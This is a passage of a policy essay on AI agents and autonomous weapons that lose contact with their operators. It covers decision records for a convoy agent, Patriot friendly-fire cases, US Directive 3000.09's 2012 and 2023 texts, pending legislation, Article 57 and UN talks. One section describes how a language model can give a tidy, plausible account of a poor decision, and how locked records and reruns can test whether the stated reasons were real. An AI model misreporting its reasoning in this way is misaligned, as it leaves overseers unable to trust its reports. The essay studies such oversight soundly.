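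### What to record and when to report it

The simplest remedy is to add a required field to every important command, giving the source of the answer: the order, a fallback, the operator or an assumption. The software can reject a command that leaves the field empty. It can also check that a claimed order or fallback exists, so the model can't easily label a guess as an instruction. If the source is an assumption, the software prompts for a short record.

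| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| The gap | May the convoy use the village road? |
| Answers considered | Permitted (0.7) or forbidden (0.3) |
| Answer chosen | Treat the road as forbidden and leave the load at the western edge |
| Evidence | Detour under water at 1.50; the order doesn't mention the village; no acknowledgement from headquarters since 1.20 |
| Time | 2.10 a.m., before the trucks unhitched |
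| What would reverse it | Permission from headquarters before 3.30 |

The last part is the most useful while the agent is still out of contact, because it specifies what the software should watch for. Under such a system, the Patriot crew's record might have listed "friendly aircraft with a failed transponder" among the answers considered and "a change in flight path" as a reason to reverse. That would have directed the crew's attention to the evidence that the board thought would probably have led to a reclassification.

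When the link returns, the agent should first send the part that headquarters can still act on, such as "Village road treated as closed. Load at west edge. Reply by 3.30 to change." The full record can follow when the link can carry it. Jacobsen and colleagues also want an AI that has worked alone to report how certain it was and flag decisions it made on incomplete data.

After the mission, a reviewer should check whether the four conditions held and ask the commander what the right answer would have been. If the same gap could arise again, the commander can write a fallback for it. After the blackout, Waymo similarly began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

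A fallback written in response to one accident can cause another. Hawley (2017), who worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes such a case in *Patriot Wars*. After the Tornado accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

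The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for permission, so this rule could have stopped the units from doing their main job. Reviewers should test a new fallback against other situations, including real attacks, before anyone relies on it.

### Objections to keeping records

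One objection is that the enemy could capture a truck and learn from its records where the orders have gaps and how the agent fills them. The truck can reduce this risk by encrypting each record with a public key, while headquarters keeps the private key needed to decrypt it. The agent still needs a readable copy of any assumption it may have to reverse, but it can delete that copy once the assumption no longer matters.

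Records also use a little bandwidth. The sample message above is about 80 characters long, or 640 bits. A very slow link of 100 bits a second would send it in about six and a half seconds, before allowing for encryption and error correction. Sensor images would take far longer, so the agent should store them and send them only if headquarters asks. If transmitting anything is too dangerous, the agent can delay the whole report.

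The most serious objection is that a record can give a tidy account of a poor decision. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice, and a reviewer who reads fifty neat records may stop checking them. The Patriot crew that fired on a friendly aircraft could have written an orderly and accurate record citing the missile symbol, the lack of a reply and the self-defence rule.

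Planners can make such records harder to fake. Where time allows, the software should lock the record before the agent acts, so that the agent can't adjust its reasons to fit the result. It should also attach the original sensor readings and messages. Afterwards, testers can rerun the decision without the evidence the agent cited. If the agent still makes the same choice every time, that evidence probably wasn't its reason. None of this proves that the agent's stated reasons were its real ones, but it lets the reviewer check what information the agent had and when.

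### Handing control back

Even an accurate report may reach an operator who no longer knows what is going on. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who monitor automated systems are slower to notice something unusual and then to take the right action. A general who asked for help after the 2003 shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the Gettysburg incident, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

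An agent that hands over every decision the moment the link returns could therefore turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. The agent should instead keep to an approved or easily reversed course while the operator catches up, and headquarters can restore its wider permissions step by step. Jacobsen and colleagues propose a gradual handover like this as a direction for research, with "autonomy logs" that let operators review and override what the AI did, but they haven't tested it. Hawley's experience suggests that operators would also need practice with difficult cases, because routine drills did not prepare Patriot crews for unfamiliar ones.

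If the enemy stops jamming and fifty convoys reconnect at once, headquarters could face a backlog like Waymo's. The software should sort the convoys' reports by whether headquarters can still change the outcome and how long it has to do so. A convoy whose load is still at the village edge should come before one that has already driven through.

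## Rules on the use of force after contact is lost

Governments have written separate rules for weapons because a weapon that misreads its orders may kill someone. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and its 2023 replacement of the same title are both public, but they differ on lost communications.

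Both versions divide weapons into two classes. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Because the class depends on who chooses the target, a weapon can lose contact with its operator without changing class. For example, a missile that homes in on a ship selected by an operator is semi-autonomous even if nobody can contact it after launch.

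### The missing sentence

A 2012 Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". Without a link, such a weapon could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but it could not select new ones. The 2023 version of the directive has no sentence stating this rule.

The old sentence was weaker than it seems, so this change does not necessarily permit a jammed drone to pick its own targets. The sentence belonged to a list of weapons that could skip a special review by senior officials. A drone that picked new targets after losing contact was not on the list, but the department could apparently still build it if those officials approved.

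Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that waits for its operator to choose targets while the link works, but chooses them itself under jamming, has such a mode and needs the review. The two versions lead to almost the same result for a drone designed to behave this way.

The 2012 and 2023 wordings differ when nobody intended the behaviour, as when a faulty software update makes a drone treat a lost link as approval to attack whatever it finds. The 2012 sentence clearly required a design that prevents this. Under the 2023 wording, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody meant it to choose targets, and the department relies on general testing to find the fault. The 2012 sentence also pointed testers to an obvious experiment, which was to cut the link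 and put a new target in front of the drone. Restoring the sentence would take little effort and would make that test hard to overlook.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the new version, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Breaking Defense later reported that he had also told reporters the release was driven by a requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. His remarks were about the document as a whole, but they suggest that the department expected other clauses to cover what the old sentence had covered.

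| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing new targets after losing contact | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not | No specific sentence, but a mode that allows it triggers senior review |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't meet the limits | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
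| "Specific target group" | Used without a definition | Defined |
| How far to reduce failures | No level given | To "acceptable levels", which need not be the lowest possible |

### What senior review adds

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three each time. The reviewers check that the design can keep attacks within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing against possible enemy action, so a careful reviewer should ask about jamming.

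The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from those the officials approved. This could matter a great deal for an agent built on a language model, since a new version of the model may respond differently to the same lost link. The directive gives no measure of what counts as substantial, so someone has to decide.

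The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress enacted a provision on notification of these waivers in the defence act for 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly reviewers treat lost links. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, no part of the department had triggered the full review before the 2023 rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has since disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it.

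### What counts as a target the operator has chosen

An operator can select a single target or a "specific target group". The Department of Defense now defines the term as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

Suppose an operator selects six tanks on a road and the drone then loses contact. The drone can attack any of the six and still count as semi-autonomous. If a seventh tank of the same model drives out of a wood, the drone can't add it to the group, no matter how high the confidence of its identification.

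Corbett's drones, described earlier, search marked areas for listed kinds of enemy equipment and report what they find. If they attacked that equipment themselves, they would be choosing targets by type, so the definition would class them as autonomous weapons. It would also cover, for the same reason, Petraeus and Flanagan's systems that strike any enemy armoured vehicle in a corridor. Both would need senior review unless an exemption applied.

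The drone may not be able to tell which tanks belong to the group. If the six tanks drive behind a hill and eight come out, the operator's selection still covers only the original six. A drone with a working link can ask the operator which ones they are, but one that has lost contact should attack only the selected tanks it has tracked without a break. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, questions whether the department's classes are precise enough for different kinds of target groups. Written guidance on how well a weapon must keep track of a group would remove part of that uncertainty.

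### Terminating an attack when nobody can answer

The most useful rule for a weapon out of contact requires it to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" when it can't complete an attack within its limits. The rule applies to both classes of weapon. A weapon with no link can't obtain input, so it must terminate the engagement.

The 2012 wording required a weapon only to "seek" input before continuing, so a designer could have claimed that a drone complied if it sent a question, received no answer and attacked anyway. The 2023 version rules this out by requiring the weapon to "obtain" input before continuing. It also covers limits on area, while the 2012 version mentioned only time.

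But a lost link alone doesn't trigger the duty. A weapon still inside its time and area limits can continue to attack without contact. The Department of Defense directive bases those limits on what the commander and operator intend, and sets no maximum. If a commander allows an attack anywhere in a province for three days, little would make the weapon stop.

The weapon also has to determine whether it is within its limits. Suppose a drone is circling 3 kilometres inside the edge of its permitted area when jamming cuts off its radio and satellite navigation. If its possible position error grows by 100 metres a minute, then after 30 minutes it could be outside the area. The directive doesn't expressly deal with uncertainty about position, but the sensible reading is that the drone must stop attacking at that point, even if its commander allowed 40 minutes. That would match Oktenli's proposal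 that a weapon lose a permission when the evidence for it fails.

A weapon still has to do something after its attack is terminated, so the commander should approve a fallback before launch. Designers also have to set limits that allow for the point at which some weapons can no longer stop. A missile two seconds from impact, for example, may have no safe way to turn aside.

The rule applies to the people who design and test weapons, who must meet it before the weapons are used. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way. Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave under every kind of jamming, but it lets the department decide how much confidence is enough.

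### Defence against fast attacks

Some autonomous weapons do not need senior review because they defend against attacks that leave no time to decide on each target separately. The exemption covers local defence of staffed bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft against attacks that are time-critical or that saturate defences with many missiles or drones at once. The weapon may select only materiel (equipment such as an incoming missile) as a target, and an operator must supervise it.

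A weapon counts as supervised here if its design lets operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The 2023 version of the directive extends the exemption to networked defences where the weapon is not at the base it protects. An enemy who cuts that network may leave the weapon running with nobody able to stop it, though it still counts as supervised because of its design. The directive doesn't specify whether the weapon may then continue to fire.

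If a defensive weapon had to stop firing whenever it lost contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming the network just before a missile attack. But these weapons can also kill friendly aircrews, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 even though its crew was present and able to hold fire. The commander should therefore decide for each site what the weapon does when the link is lost. The commander might let it continue for ten minutes at a base with no friendly aircraft nearby, but require the local crew to take over at a base beside a busy airfield.

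In 2023 the Department of Defense also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when the attack isn't time-critical. If the convoy's trucks carried a gun that automatically shot down drones, the gun might qualify, but the operator who is supposed to supervise it could have lost contact with it.

### Which failures are acceptable

The directive lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, along with decoys, software errors and human mistakes. Designers therefore have to plan for a lost link and reduce both the chance that it leads to an unintended attack and the harm if it does.

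The Department of Defense added in 2023 that this means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This is generally fair, because a weapon that never fires can't protect anyone. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable level. If a drone attacked the wrong target once in 1,000 flights with a good link and once in 100 under jamming, two reviewers could read the same text and disagree about whether the department should field it.

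### Systems the directive doesn't cover

The directive would not apply to the convoy, because it excludes unarmed platforms and carrying ammunition as cargo doesn't make a truck a weapon. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover a headquarters agent that plans routes, ranks reports or suggests targets, unless the agent is part of a particular weapon.

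This leaves out much of what language-model agents are likely to do. If a planning agent loses contact with an intelligence database and substitutes a target's old location, an operator could pass the error on to a weapon that then works perfectly. CSIS proposes partly closing this gap by treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. The proposal would cover such a planning agent but not a convoy agent, and it requires distinguishing software that selects targets from software that only sorts information for someone who does.

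NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. If that means a person approves each attack, it conflicts with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. If it means a person activates the weapon and is responsible for its use, it fits the definition but doesn't determine what the weapon should do when a question arises after the link fails.

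### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update it, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires a review every year.

The memorandum calls for AI that is both "controllable" and "robust", but these aims can conflict when a link is lost. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either with a weapon they can't contact. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the designers didn't intend, which favours a weapon that keeps fighting when jammed. A new directive could reconcile the two with a minimum set of permitted actions like Oktenli's,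 as long as the set excluded choosing new targets. The memorandum leaves that decision to the department.

It also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without federal approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that the military depends on. The government, rather than the company that supplied the model, would therefore have to set most of the limits on what a weapon does out of contact. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

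Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked six questions, which cover:

- preventing attacks on friendly forces;
- whether adversaries might use accidents to push American bases out of allied countries;
- enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths;
- protecting civilians in host countries;
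- briefing allies on weapons in their territory;
- the staff assigned to reduce civilian harm.

None of the six questions is about lost communications. The one on manipulation comes closest, since an enemy could jam a weapon to provoke a mistake. A seventh question, on what each weapon does when its link fails near friendly troops, would have addressed the subject directly.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished one without releasing it, but the latest public version is from January 2023. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The military may therefore have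 many more machines that can lose contact before outsiders learn which rules apply to those machines.

### What Congress might change

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of these rules into law. According to Liang, its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

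Manual control doesn't help when the operator can't reach the weapon. The fail-safe requirement would help only if the department interpreted it to cover actions a weapon takes by itself, such as breaking off an attack when contact is lost. The records would be more useful, because a weapon can keep them without a link. The committee also wants a central collection of failures and near misses, which could show how often weapons fail after losing contact.

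The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, but Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The 2023 directive omits the old sentence and relies on testing to catch some of what that sentence prohibited, so a smaller office would make the omission matter more.

The House version, H.R. 8800, is less specific. It instructs the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The bill reached floor debate, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version by its bill number, S. 4784. Neither version appears to have become law by early December, so the Senate's requirements remain proposals.

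### The duty to cancel an attack

Treaties add duties that a defence department can't change. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this duty part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

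The duty applies in cases that the directive's limits do not cover. Suppose a drone loses contact on its way to attack a bridge that enemy tanks are using. Ten minutes later, the tanks leave and a column of refugees starts to cross. The drone is still inside its permitted area with half an hour left, so its limits allow the attack, but a person who saw the bridge would have to call it off.

Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that nobody can contact is compatible with this duty. Some argue that limits set at launch can be enough. According to the Defense Department's law of war manual, these rules bind people, not the weapons themselves. On that basis, commanders meet the duty by acting on what they know and can do. The law doesn't forbid artillery shells even though crews can't recall them after firing. If a commander restricts a drone to a few minutes, a small area and a narrow set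 of targets, relevant circumstances are unlikely to change before it strikes.

Critics answer that a shell is in the air for a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours. If a commander chooses a weapon that can't receive a cancellation for that long, new facts can't become apparent to anyone able to act on them, and the duty to cancel would have no effect in the cases where it is most needed. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, and critics can argue that these include choosing one with a better link, or waiting if the target will still be there later.

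The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons recommends both limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and human supervision that allows people to intervene in time. A weapon whose communications are jammed can stay within those limits, but people can't supervise it or intervene.

How serious the objection is depends heavily on how long a weapon is out of contact and where. The next table uses invented figures for the hourly chance of an event that should stop the attack.

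| Time out of contact | Open sea, 0.1% per hour | Near a town, 5% per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 5% |
| 6 hours | 0.6% | 26% |

Launch limits could almost entirely replace a cancellation order at sea, even over six hours, but near a town they could do so only for a short flight. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes unlawful, and a commander can rarely measure the rate. Still, the comparison suggests that a single rule for every weapon without a link would be either too strict at sea or too loose near a town.

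The weapon's own sensors could supply some of the missing information. If the drone detects refugees on the bridge and breaks off, it achieves the duty's purpose. If its sensors caught half of the relevant changes, the 26 per cent chance of missing one would fall to about 13 per cent. But some changes can't be seen from the air, such as the start of a ceasefire or an enemy retreat that has already left the bridge without military value. Judging whether civilian harm is excessive requires knowing how much the attack still matters, and that information usually comes over the link.

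The critics have the better argument about long searches near civilians. A commander who expects jamming there should set an early time for the drone to stop attacking, because the jamming may prevent anyone from stopping it after launch.

Article 57 also applies to the convoy, although the directive does not. Its first paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which include moving ammunition. Under Article 58, forces should also avoid, as far as feasible, placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. Ammunition is a lawful target for the enemy, so leaving the trailers at the edge of a village could draw fire onto the village. The commander should consider this risk before approving that fallback, and should tell the agent how far from the houses the trailers have to be.

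### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The talks require consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The draft from these talks, as Davidovic describes it, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The wording doesn't settle what should happen when a link fails. A state that favours autonomous weapons can argue that a commander exercises enough judgement and control by setting tight limits before launch, even if jamming then cuts the link. This position is close to the "meaningful human command" that Hepworth and colleagues favour. A state that wants stricter rules can reply that control has to last until the strike, and that "context-appropriate" rules out sending a weapon out of contact into areas where civilians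 may appear. The wording allows both readings, which probably made it easier for states to accept.

The 2023 report by the group of experts running the talks came closer to a practical rule. It said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A weapon can store all of these limits on board, so they still apply without a link. But they don't cover what the weapon should do if the facts change while it is within those limits, as in the bridge example.

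States asked the group to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Whatever the conference decided, the designer of a jammable weapon couldn't tell from the phrase alone what to build. A treaty could give designers that guidance by requiring every weapon to have an approved response to losing contact, and by forbidding it to choose new targets until contact returns. The ban on choosing new targets would go further than the sentence the United States dropped in 2023, which applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. States that rely on automatic missile defence would probably insist on an exception, and they would then have to agree on how long a defensive weapon may keep firing when nobody can stop it.
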